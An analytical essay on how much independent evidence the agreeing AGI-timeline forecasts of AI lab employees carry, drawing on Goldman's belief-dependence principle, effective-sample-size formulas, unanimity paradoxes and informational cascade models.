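# Correlated Judgment Among Employees of the Same AI Lab: How Many Independent Forecasts Do Insiders Provide?

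## Why the number of insider voices can mislead

Many employees of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (insiders) expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, within a few years. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can do. Most outsiders cannot check the technical case for these forecasts, but they can count the insiders who make them. People often treat that count as evidence, reasoning that a forecast shared by so many of those closest to the work must have some merit. The strength of that argument depends on how independently the insiders formed their views, a problem that statisticians study as correlated forecasts and philosophers as belief dependence.

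Many insider voices support what Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, calls the San Francisco Consensus. He explained the name in a March 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), saying that "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway". On this view, AI agents will soon do AI research, a company with a thousand researchers will be able to add perhaps a million artificial ones, and superintelligence will arrive within two to three years. Schmidt himself was more guarded about the science and said that AI systems were not yet improving themselves. In an earlier essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he similarly wrote that most leaders of the field agree on a few central premises, including short timelines. He has also joked that most believers in the consensus live and work in San Francisco, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former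 Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. The joke fairly describes the problem with counting believers, since a belief whose holders mostly share a city and an industry may have far fewer sources than holders.

Journalists repeat the argument. In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the New York Times told his podcast audience that AGI was close. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, complained that Klein gave little reason for this beyond a good experience with one research tool and the fact that people in industry and government had told him so. Marcus also thinks the companies had persuaded many non-technical officials that AGI was close. If he is right, Klein's two groups of sources count as only one, since the officials were repeating what the companies had told them.

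The lists have grown since. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) listed worried researchers at several labs, and 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

Suppose one well-informed employee says transformative AI is three years away, and a listener finds her credible enough to raise the probability they give that forecast from 10% to 30%. If a hundred more employees of the same company agreed, and each counted for as much as she did, the listener would be at 96% after four employees, including her, and nearly certain after a hundred. Hardly anyone would accept that, but it is also hard to believe that the other hundred add no evidence.

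### Private signals and shared information

A smaller case has the same structure. Five colleagues tell a traveller that the evening train is running late. Four of them read it on the station's departure board, and the fifth got a text from a sister on the train. The board provides shared information, which is evidence that several forecasters hold, so each of their forecasts reflects it again. The text is a private signal, which is evidence that only one person has.

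Conditional independence means that once you know the truth, learning one person's judgment doesn't help you predict another's. Suppose the train is on time. If one board reader says "late", the board must be wrong, and the other three will make the same mistake, so their judgments are not conditionally independent. A fault in the board doesn't affect the sister, so her brother's report is conditionally independent of theirs. He and the board readers will still agree most of the time, but this agreement is harmless because it arises from both sources usually being right. Agreement is misleading when it would persist even if the claim were false.

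Suppose trains run late half the time, and the board and the sister are each right nine times in ten. The first board reader's report raises the odds of a late train from even to 9 to 1. The other three board readers don't change the odds, but the brother's report raises them to 81 to 1. If all five colleagues had instead relied on their own relatives on the train, the same five reports would have raised the odds to 59,049 to 1.

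The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), derived the general rule. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X_H$ and $Y_H$ stand for the facts that experts X and Y believe it. When a listener learns that both believe it, Bayes' theorem tells the listener to multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X_H \mid H)}{P(X_H \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y_H \mid X_H, H)}{P(Y_H \mid X_H, \text{not } H)}$$

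The left-hand fraction measures the evidence from X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with probability 1 whether $H$ is true or false, so the right-hand fraction equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, provided the figure is 40% whether $H$ is true or false. Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

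Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the view independently of X, for example as a second eyewitness or by running a separate experiment. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked for objections that X never considered, and found that those objections fail.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who doesn't know which experts have talked to each other should treat them as independent until something shows otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in one field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person. Pollock's default looks even weaker for people who share an employer, a chief executive and a set of internal documents.

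### Four reasons why colleagues agree

A hundred employees might all expect AGI soon because they have all seen the same good evidence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that lab staff work with unreleased models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months ahead. The value of this access is uncertain. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate it at about two and a half months of foresight for a well-connected outside researcher, and the staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers. If such evidence explains the agreement, the first employee to describe it conveys most of its value. The next few make it less likely that she invented or misread the result, but they do much less to show that the result means AGI is near, because they are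 all interpreting the same result.

Colleagues may also have copied one another. Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee as watching the models improve all day, then spending nights and weekends talking about them with people who are just as absorbed. In economists' models of informational cascades, even fully rational people follow those who spoke first. Philosophers dispute how much a copied opinion is worth. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three equally able classmates. Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna has the other, which seems to favour Beth and Chad's answer until the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth.

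Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett is answering, thinks that Chad's opinion may still count for something, since he may have checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, before he copied her. David Coady goes further in *When experts disagree* (2006), where he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and finds the guru and rumour examples unconvincing. Barnett's own proposal accommodates much of Lackey's point. He asks how well a listener who knows one opinion could have predicted the other. If the prediction is certain, the two opinions count as one, but if Chad might have rejected a bad answer, his opinion adds a little. By that standard, an engineer who adopts her team leader's forecast after seriously looking for flaws in it provides some additional evidence, while an engineer who would have adopted any forecast the team leader held provides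 none.

Rewards can also bias insiders in the same direction. Marcus argues that the industry needs people to believe in imminent AGI to justify its valuations, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly holds that AGI that always seems close keeps investment flowing to the largest firms. Neither argument requires anyone to lie. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Most of those researchers were presumably sincere. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community than about one person's fee, because the shared bias also affects the colleagues whom a listener might otherwise ask for a second opinion.

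The reward explanation fits some insiders better than others. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works at the company, responded by putting the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%. Coxon's resignation is hard to explain by salary, since he gave his up, although fame is also a reward. But his departure doesn't show that he formed his view independently, since until that week he had the same colleagues and saw the same models as everyone else.

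Finally, the employees may all be right for separate reasons. One has watched training results beat her predictions for three years. Another finds that an agent now does the work he was hired to do, and someone on a third team sees the models pass tests that she designed to be too hard for them. If they would also have spoken up had their own results been disappointing, their reports are partly independent, and each additional one adds evidence.

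In all four cases, an outsider hears a hundred people say "three years". The cases differ in what those people would say if AGI were far off. Staff who had drawn on separate evidence would disagree with one another, at least somewhat. Staff who had all copied a mistaken colleague, seen the same misleading result, or stood to gain from the belief would still be unanimous. An outsider cannot observe what staff would have said under those conditions, and so cannot tell from the agreement alone which case applies. Most labs probably contain some of each.

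Unanimity can even be evidence against independence. In the train example, suppose the traveller thinks it equally likely that his colleagues all read the same board and that each had a separate source, with every source right nine times in ten. One report that the train is late gives odds of 9 to 1, and three matching reports give about 16 to 1. Further agreement then lowers the odds, to 15 to 1 after five reports and back to 9 to 1 after a hundred. Even if the train really was late, a hundred separate sources would all say so only about three times in 100,000. The colleagues therefore almost certainly all read the board, and their hundred reports are about as strong as one. Real insiders are not unanimous, and a forecast of a date contains more information than a yes or no. Still, the example suggests that a few dissenters inside a lab should make the majority's view more persuasive, since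 they are a sign that people there think for themselves.

### Correlated does not mean wrong

Insiders' forecasts can be correlated and still be right. Dependence limits how much later forecasts add to the first, but it doesn't make the first less reliable. The board readers were right nine times in ten, so the traveller had no reason to drop below 90% confidence on learning that they had all read the same board.

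A single insider's forecast can also be strong evidence. Suppose eleven people guess independently whether the train is late, each is right 60% of the time, and all eleven agree. Their agreement moves even odds to about 86 to 1. One railway controller who is right 99% of the time moves them to 99 to 1 alone. An employee who has seen a decisive result from an unreleased model could be like the controller, and it would be a mistake to dismiss her forecast because her colleagues say the same.

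Counts of sceptics can mislead in the same way. AI Now answers the companies with a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But those researchers have read many of the same papers and may share blind spots. Barnett gives an extreme example. One woman judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, millions of people judge by its strut, and both methods are 90% reliable. She says female and the millions say male. Everyone applies their method correctly, so exactly one method has failed on this bird. An onlooker has no evidence about which one, and so should stay at even odds. Comparing the two camps' AI forecasts similarly depends on how many different methods each camp uses and how good each method is. Goldman likewise concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members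 are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

Estimating how many independent forecasts insiders provide requires knowing how correlated their errors are. Probability theory can convert that correlation into an effective number of forecasts, which is the number of independent forecasts that would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones, but the correlation itself has to be estimated from evidence. Experiments can show how copying and discussion change a group's accuracy because the experimenter knows the right answer, though the subjects are mostly strangers with little at stake. Histories of failed decisions involve high stakes, but the historian may have gone looking for conformity after the fact. Forecasting records from companies and professional economists allow shared error to be measured directly, although on questions much easier than the arrival of AGI. Surveys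 and public statements by lab staff cover the right people and the right question, but they record agreement rather than error. The outcomes of the most important forecasts are not yet known, so nobody can yet measure how correlated the insiders' errors on them are.

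## How much evidence a group of correlated forecasts carries

Suppose a listener asks $n$ insiders in which year transformative AI will arrive, and their forecasts typically miss by four years (the standard deviation, $\sigma$). Assume for now that the insiders have no general tendency to be early or late. The error correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly two insiders tend to miss in the same direction on the same question. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and one insider's forecast is five years too early, the best guess is that her colleague's is a year and a half too early. If $\rho$ were zero, her error would not help predict his.

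### From a headcount to an effective number

The variance of an average measures how far it tends to miss. To find it, add the variance of every forecast to the covariance of every pair, then divide by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and, counting each pair in both orders, $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

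For independent forecasts the bracket equals 1 and the variance is just $\sigma^2/n$. Setting $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the variance of the correlated average gives the effective number of forecasts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.3, forecasts from a hundred colleagues carry as much evidence as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent forecasts. The second colleague adds about half an independent forecast, the tenth adds 0.06, and the thousandth adds less than 0.00001.

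The effective number of independent forecasts cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many insiders are asked. Each insider's error has a part shared by all of them and an individual part, and the shared part makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the variance. Averaging many forecasts cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part at full size. In the example, one insider typically misses by 4 years and the average of a hundred misses by 2.2 years, as would the average of a million. The average of a hundred independent forecasts would typically miss by about five months.

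Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, described $m$ dependent experts as worth $k$ independent ones, and noted that in some cases it is only possible to bound $k$. The formula above gives an exact value because it assumes that everyone is equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Neither assumption is true of a real lab, where two researchers on one team presumably have more in common than either has with an engineer who works on chips.

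### Several labs

The largest such difference is probably between colleagues and people at rival companies. Suppose there are $k$ labs with $m$ forecasters each, and that errors have correlation $\rho_w$ within a lab and a lower correlation $\rho_b$ between labs. The same sum of variances and covariances gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho_w+(k-1)m\rho_b}$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a lab and $\rho_b = 0.2$ between labs, a hundred people at one lab are worth 2.0 independent forecasts, and three labs of a hundred people each are worth about 3.3. Three people, one from each lab, are worth 2.1, slightly more than the hundred colleagues. No number of labs could be worth more than $1/\rho_b$, or five independent forecasts, because people across the industry share some of their errors.

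Suppose 300 people each sign a forecast, 280 of them from one lab and ten from each of two others. The average of all 300 forecasts carries about as much evidence as 2.2 independent forecasts. If a listener averages each lab's forecasts first and then averages the three results, the figure rises to about 3.2.

### Common bias

So far nobody has leaned early or late. If everyone does, the formula leaves that out, because a variance measures only the scatter around the group's usual tendency. Write $b$ for the common bias, the amount by which the whole group tends to be early. The average squared miss is then

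$$b^2+\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Only the last term shrinks as more people join. If insiders' forecasts are biased three years early and the other numbers are as before, one insider typically misses by 5 years, the average of a hundred by 3.7, and the average of ten thousand also by 3.7.

Correlated error and common bias look identical on a single question but differ over many. Forecasters with correlated errors will all be early on one question and all late on the next, while a group biased toward early dates will be early nearly every time. Someone with a long record of the group's forecasts could measure the bias and subtract it, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. A listener who suspects a common bias without knowing its size or direction should treat it as extra correlation. If the bias could plausibly be three years either way, the correlation in the example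 rises from 0.3 to 0.55, the ceiling falls from 3.3 forecasts to 1.8, and each forecast is less precise than it seemed.

### Updating a probability

Many insiders give a probability rather than a date. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the matching rule from Bayes' theorem. It uses the logarithm of the odds, because independent evidence adds on that scale. For $N$ equally accurate, well-calibrated and equally correlated experts, the listener adds up how far each forecast would move the log-odds from their starting point, then divides the total by $1+(N-1)\rho$. If all $N$ forecasts are identical, together they move the log-odds $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ times as far as one would. This is the effective number again, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the experts' log-odds once the truth is fixed.

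In the earlier example, one credible employee moved a listener from 10% to 30%. The table shows what probability the listener should assign if a hundred equally credible colleagues give the same forecast.

| Error correlation | Ten colleagues are worth | A hundred are worth | Ceiling | Listener's probability after a hundred agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 90% |
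| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 37% |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people provide only about as much evidence as three independent people, a reduction of nearly 97%. That still raises the listener's probability to 90%, because three independent people of that credibility provide a lot of evidence. At a correlation of 0.8, the hundred provide barely more evidence than one person. The correlation therefore matters much more than whether ten or a thousand people have spoken.

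Kahn also subtracts each expert's usual bias before combining the forecasts. If an insider's forecast exceeds the baseline only by her usual optimism, the listener should not change their estimate.

Ignoring the correlation between forecasts, an error known as correlation neglect, makes the combined forecast less accurate. Kahn simulated ten experts forecasting 500 yes-or-no events, with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as the full model, which accounts for correlation, when they were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. A plain average of the probabilities was underconfident at low correlations but did about as well as the full model at 0.5.

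### When a second believer adds evidence

A single correlation describes a whole group, while Goldman's test applies to two particular people, X and Y. Y passes if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Partial conditional independence from X is enough to pass. Goldman calls someone who fails a non-discriminating reflector of X. Someone who fails may still be reliable. A guru's blind followers, for example, are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they believe all the same things. A listener who checked their track records could find them all impressive, but would still be wrong to count each follower's agreement as additional evidence.

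Coady objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of going by how many people hold a view. He still thinks Goldman's principle points toward something true, which he explains using the economics of informational cascades. Thomas Kelly agrees with Goldman, and Barnett quotes him as writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Adam Elga disagrees with Kelly about how far to defer to an equally qualified person who reaches the opposite view, but he considers the need for independence completely uncontroversial.

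Jennifer Lackey raises the most detailed objection, which is that a follower may have vetted the source before copying it. She agrees that a follower who merely parrots the source adds nothing, but she attributes this to the follower's irrationality and so thinks no special principle about dependence is needed. Barnett replies that such a follower may reason badly but still be exactly as accurate as the source. If a listener cares about accuracy, only the dependence can explain why the follower's opinion adds nothing.

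Goldman's test can accommodate most of what Lackey wants. In Barnett's exam example, suppose Beth is right five times in six on questions with two possible answers. Chad checks her work before copying it, and he catches half of her mistakes without adding any of his own. He always agrees when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is right, from 5:1 to 10:1. Agreement from a classmate who was as accurate as Beth and worked alone would multiply the odds by five. But if Chad caught nine mistakes in ten, his agreement would multiply the odds by ten, making it stronger evidence than the classmate's even though he started from Beth's answer.

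An employee who tries hard to find a flaw in the company's forecast and fails can add more evidence than an outsider who made a separate forecast. How much she adds depends on how likely she was to find a flaw if there was one, and to say so. Her job title and her claim to have thought it through are weak evidence that she would have done so. A record of rejecting some of the company's earlier forecasts would be better evidence.

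### Colleagues who have already pooled their views

Dependence can also make the first insider's forecast more informative. Barnett describes a student, Dawn, who asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the majority view. Her answer adds nothing for a listener who has already heard all three friends. But if each friend works independently and is right nine times in ten, Dawn is right about 97% of the time, so a listener who can ask only one person should ask her.

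*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) analyses the case where experts compare forecasts before reporting to an outsider who doesn't know who talked to whom. Each expert reports the average of the forecasts she has seen, including her own, and the outsider averages the reports. If every expert consults the same number of colleagues, the outsider loses nothing. For example, if all ten members of a team talk to each other, they will all report the same figure, but that figure is the average of all ten original forecasts.

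Fernandes found that unequal influence causes the damage, which is worst in sparse networks where everyone consults one central person. Suppose nine engineers each discuss their forecasts only with their team leader, who hears from all nine. When an outsider averages the ten reports, the leader's original forecast gets 46% of the weight and each engineer's gets 6%. If the original errors were independent, the ten reports carry as much evidence as 4.1 independent forecasts.

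When insiders all give the same date, they may have carefully pooled everyone's evidence, or one senior person may have influenced them all. In both cases a second insider's forecast adds nothing to the first, but the first is worth much more if the staff pooled what they knew.

### What an average does to private evidence

Averaging a group's forecasts can waste most of what the group knows, even if its members never talk to each other. Suppose a hundred insiders have all seen the same internal chart of training results, which suggests a certain year. Each also has a private signal that is as informative as the chart and suggests its own year. Each insider's sensible forecast is halfway between the two years.

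When a listener averages the hundred forecasts, the chart keeps half of the total weight because it appears in every forecast, while each private signal gets only 0.5%. The best estimate would weight all 101 pieces of evidence equally, at just under 1% each. The average therefore gives the chart about fifty times the weight it should have, and each private signal about half. Any two of these forecasts have an error correlation of 0.5, so by the formula the hundred are worth 2.0 independent forecasts.

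If the listener could also see the chart, he could remove its influence from each forecast, recover the hundred private signals, and weight them and the chart properly. The same insiders would then be worth about fifty forecasts. The ceiling of $1/\rho$ applies to someone who hears only conclusions, and a listener who also learns what the insiders have in common can do far better. Asking an insider what she has seen that her colleagues haven't is therefore often more useful than asking another colleague for a forecast.

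Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, thinks the usual explanation, that an average counts shared information too many times, is not entirely accurate. In his example, one doctor reads a patient's scan, another reads a blood test, and each says the patient has a 90% chance of being healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, but the average and the median are both 90%. The doctors' findings each add something to the answer, whereas the insiders' signals were competing estimates of the same year. Satopää shows that when evidence adds up in this way, an average gives shared information the right weight and private information too little. Both explanations imply that private information gets too little weight relative to shared information. With a hundred forecasters, the average gives each private signal a hundredth of the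 weight it gives the shared one, when the two should have equal weight.

### When unanimity weakens the case

So far, the listener has known how correlated the group was, and another person's agreement could add little evidence but never weakened it. If the listener is unsure about the correlation, agreement is also evidence of how correlated the group is, as it was for the traveller whose colleagues might all have read the same departure board.

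In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how confidence in a suspect's guilt changes as more witnesses pick the same person from a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up was biased, for example because the suspect looked conspicuous, in which case 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect whether guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in guilt peaks below 95% at three unanimous witnesses and then declines. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten are still less convincing than three.

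The paper connects this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that a defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict. The court had 23 members for ordinary capital cases. In the line-up model, the probability of guilt would be barely above one half if 23 witnesses were unanimous.

For a lab, suppose there is a 10% chance that the culture or the incentives are such that everyone would say AGI is near regardless of the truth. Otherwise each employee judges independently, and says yes with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio, by which the listener should multiply the odds, for $n$ unanimous employees is

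$$\frac{0.1+0.9\times 0.8^n}{0.1+0.9\times 0.3^n}$$

A yes from one employee has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 in favor of AGI. For unanimous yes answers, the ratio is 4.5 with three employees, 2.0 with ten and 1.1 with twenty. After ten unanimous yes answers, a listener who began at even odds on AGI should raise their estimate of the chance that the employees would have said yes regardless of the truth from 10% to about 67%.

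If eight of the ten say yes and two say no, the ratio is about 209. The two dissenters are evidence against AGI being near, but they also prove that this isn't a lab where everyone says yes whether or not AGI is near, which affects the ratio much more.

The figure of 209 depends heavily on the assumption that a biased lab has no dissenters. If each employee in a biased lab instead says yes with probability 0.95, the ratio for eight yes answers out of ten falls from 209 to about 32, and the ratio for nine out of ten falls from 1,948 to about 9. The direction of the result is the same under both assumptions, but its size is not reliable.

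The result also assumes that the bias is equally likely whether AGI is near or far. If labs were more prone to uniform optimism when AGI was near, even a unanimous and thoroughly biased lab would be some evidence that it was near. Another assumption is that biased employees' answers carry no information about the truth. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test still discriminates slightly, confidence first falls and then, with enough results, climbs back towards certainty. Finally, the result assumes that the listener hears from everyone who was asked. If the two dissenters stay silent, eight matching answers look unanimous and the ratio drops from 209 to 2.5. An open letter has the same problem because it shows who signed but not who declined.

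### When nobody knows the correlation

A listener who knows how reliable each source is, but not how the sources are correlated, might want a rule that works whatever the correlation is. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies this problem. For a choice between two actions when there are two possible states of the world, the listener gets the best guaranteed result by following the single most informative source and ignoring the rest. In the paper's example, a health agency must decide whether to give a Covid treatment to patients who have either Covid or flu. Using cough alone guarantees an average payoff of 8.5, using fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. When the agency must also decide on a separate flu treatment, it does best to use cough for one decision and fever for the other.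 Similarly, a listener with several questions about AI might take each one to the insider who knows most about it.

This rule is designed for the worst case, which may be too pessimistic for someone with even a rough idea of the correlation. It also requires knowing how good each source is. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, proved that if the listener knows only the forecasts, no method of combining two of them can guarantee a better result than always saying 50%. In their proof, each expert has a clue that is useless alone, so both say 50%, although the two clues together would settle the question.

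Even with many independent experts, a listener can't tell what their forecasts imply without knowing what they believed before they saw their evidence. Suppose a thousand insiders with separate evidence all say there is a 30% chance that AGI is close. If they had all started at 10%, each of them has seen evidence that AGI is close, and together their evidence makes it nearly certain. If they had all started at 60%, the same forecasts make it nearly certain that AGI is not close.

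## Models of how colleagues come to repeat one another

Colleagues can make the same mistake even if each of them is honest, intelligent and trying to be right. Two papers showed this independently. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) found that people who can see earlier decisions will reasonably copy them instead of using their own information, and that the group does worse as a result. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the effect an informational cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier choices and so stop revealing their own information.

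### A cascade, person by person

Suppose the employees of a lab take turns predicting whether AGI will arrive by 2030. Yes and no start out equally likely. Each employee has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the clues are independent given the right answer. Employees hear every earlier answer but not the clue behind it. Each one tries to be right and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

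Ann goes first and says yes because her clue points to yes. Bob can tell what her clue was. If his clue also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol has now heard two people say yes. Ann's answer reveals her clue and raises the odds that yes is correct to 7 to 3. Bob's answer is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. After hearing Ann, he would say yes 85% of the time if yes is correct and 65% of the time if it isn't. Together the two answers put the odds at about 3.05 to 1, a probability of about 75%. If Carol's own clue points to no, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, which still favours yes, so she says yes whatever her clue is.

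Dan knows that Carol would have said yes whatever her own clue was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same choice she did and also says yes, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their clues would have cancelled out, and Carol would have had only her own clue to go on, as Ann did.

The first two people are both right 59.5% of the time, both wrong 19.5% of the time, and split 21% of the time. Since a split restarts the process, the chance that the group ends in a wrong cascade is

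$$\frac{0.195}{0.595+0.195}\approx 0.247$$

The group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, while one employee working alone would be wrong 30% of the time. If the employees had pooled their clues, the majority of eleven clues would be wrong only 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 clues about once in 77,000 times. Cascades also start quickly, with only about a 0.04% chance that none has begun after ten people.

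### How much evidence a long cascade contains

After a thousand employees in a row have said yes, the odds are still 3.05 to 1, because only Ann's and Bob's answers depended on their own clues. On the log-odds scale, the thousand answers carry as much evidence as 1.3 independent clues.

If the company then publishes a result that points to no and is no more reliable than one employee's clue, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, and the next employee goes back to using her own clue. If she and the colleague after her both have clues that point to no, everyone who follows will say no. Even a published result that was right only 57% of the time would make the next employee use her clue again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch contrast this fragility with the conformity that comes from punishing dissenters or wanting to fit in, because that kind of conformity gets stronger as more people join.

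A slightly better-informed first speaker makes the group less accurate. If Ann's clue is right 72% of the time and everyone knows it, Bob and everyone after him follow her even when their own clues disagree. The company then relies on her clue alone and is right 72% of the time instead of 75%. A chief executive who announces a date at a staff meeting could have this effect if employees think he is only a little better informed than they are. The Sanhedrin, the court that freed a defendant whom every judge voted to convict, also guarded against this. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that, according to the Talmud, the court's judges voted in inverse order of seniority.

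A listener could tell a cascade from shared good evidence by asking employees for their clues instead of their answers. When a cascade has settled on the wrong answer, about 70% of the unreported clues point against that answer. Colleagues who share good evidence can describe it, and one modest contrary result should hardly change their minds.

### What weakens a cascade

Cascades depend on coarse answers. If each employee states an exact probability, her clue always moves her answer slightly, so the next person can work out what the clue was. But adding only a few options can backfire. In an example from the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and the penalty is the squared distance between the answer and the truth. If clues are right 70% of the time, the first person expects a penalty of 0.3 for following her clue. If she may also answer one half,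 she expects a penalty of only 0.25 for doing so, and she gives that answer whatever her clue says. Her answer reveals nothing, so everyone after her faces the same choice and also answers one half. Five evenly spaced options work much better than three at this accuracy, but if clues are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

A forecast of a specific year is a fairly fine-grained answer, unless people round it to "within three years". Signing an open letter is a yes-or-no choice, so it is more prone to cascades if people can see who has already signed. But fine-grained choices may not prevent herding. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that investors still herd even with continuous choices if the model also lets them decide when to act.

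Sharing evidence works better than sharing conclusions. If Carol could see Ann's and Bob's clues, and everyone after her could see all the earlier ones, a large staff would almost surely settle on the right answer. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models people who receive new evidence in every period but see only each other's choices. With normally distributed evidence, a group of any size learns more slowly in the long run than four people who show each other their evidence, so a group of a hundred uses at most 4% of its private information. A wrong consensus can last a long time even after every member has strong private evidence against it, because each member sees the others still making the same choice. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink for groups whose members are too eager to agree, but nobody in this model wants to conform.

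Even when people report exact probabilities, a listener loses information if they share a source she hasn't seen. Suppose ten engineers have each talked to the same head of research, and each states a probability that combines her own clue with his. In the model in Dasaratha and He's *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019), a listener who hasn't heard from the head of research gets the equivalent of 3.6 clues from the ten engineers. She would get fewer than four however many engineers she asked. As with the internal chart of training results, she could recover all eleven clues if she also heard the head of research's estimate.

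The loss continues when each cohort of staff learns from the one before. Dasaratha and He consider cohorts in which everyone hears from the same number of predecessors and every pair of colleagues has the same number of those predecessors in common. They prove that the staff eventually gain fewer than two clues' worth of accuracy per cohort, even if each cohort has thousands of members. A mentorship programme can recover nearly all of the loss if senior staff tell newcomers what they themselves observed. Dividing staff into groups that don't talk to each other gives executives better information, but the staff in those groups learn less.

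Very strong private signals can also end a cascade. In the example, anyone whose clue was right more than about 75% of the time would follow it even against a thousand colleagues. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) analyses sequential learning in a much more general setting. The 1996 draft states that a wrong herd can arise if and only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. Without such a limit, someone eventually has evidence strong enough to overturn the error, though this may take a very long time.

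A group can also avoid permanent error if some members ignore the others and report only their own signals. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, found that the best rule makes each person's chance of doing this inversely proportional to their place in line. If signals are right 70% of the time, about 110 of the first thousand people would do it, and about 170 of the first ten thousand. The others wouldn't need to know who these people were.

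### Cascades among researchers who talk every day

Researchers who discuss experiments every day see much of each other's evidence. If a training run fails, the team looks at the same results instead of inferring the failure from a colleague's opinion. New results arrive constantly, and each one can disrupt a mistaken consensus. A wrong cascade among close colleagues therefore probably doesn't last long on narrow technical questions.

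The arrival date of AGI is a harder case because an experiment bears on it only through a long argument about what the result implies, and people can repeat the argument's conclusion much more easily than its steps. An employee is also unlikely to have private evidence strong enough to settle the date. Recruiters, lawyers and other staff outside research may hear little except conclusions, so their forecasts are more likely to be part of a cascade. If so, a second researcher's forecast should usually add more information than a second recruiter's, even if the researcher and recruiter are equally confident.

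### Agreeing to protect a reputation

Employees may also agree in public while doubting in private, unlike people in a cascade, who believe what they say. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantive private information. In this behaviour, called reputational herding, people agree with others because being wrong alone hurts their reputations more than being wrong together.

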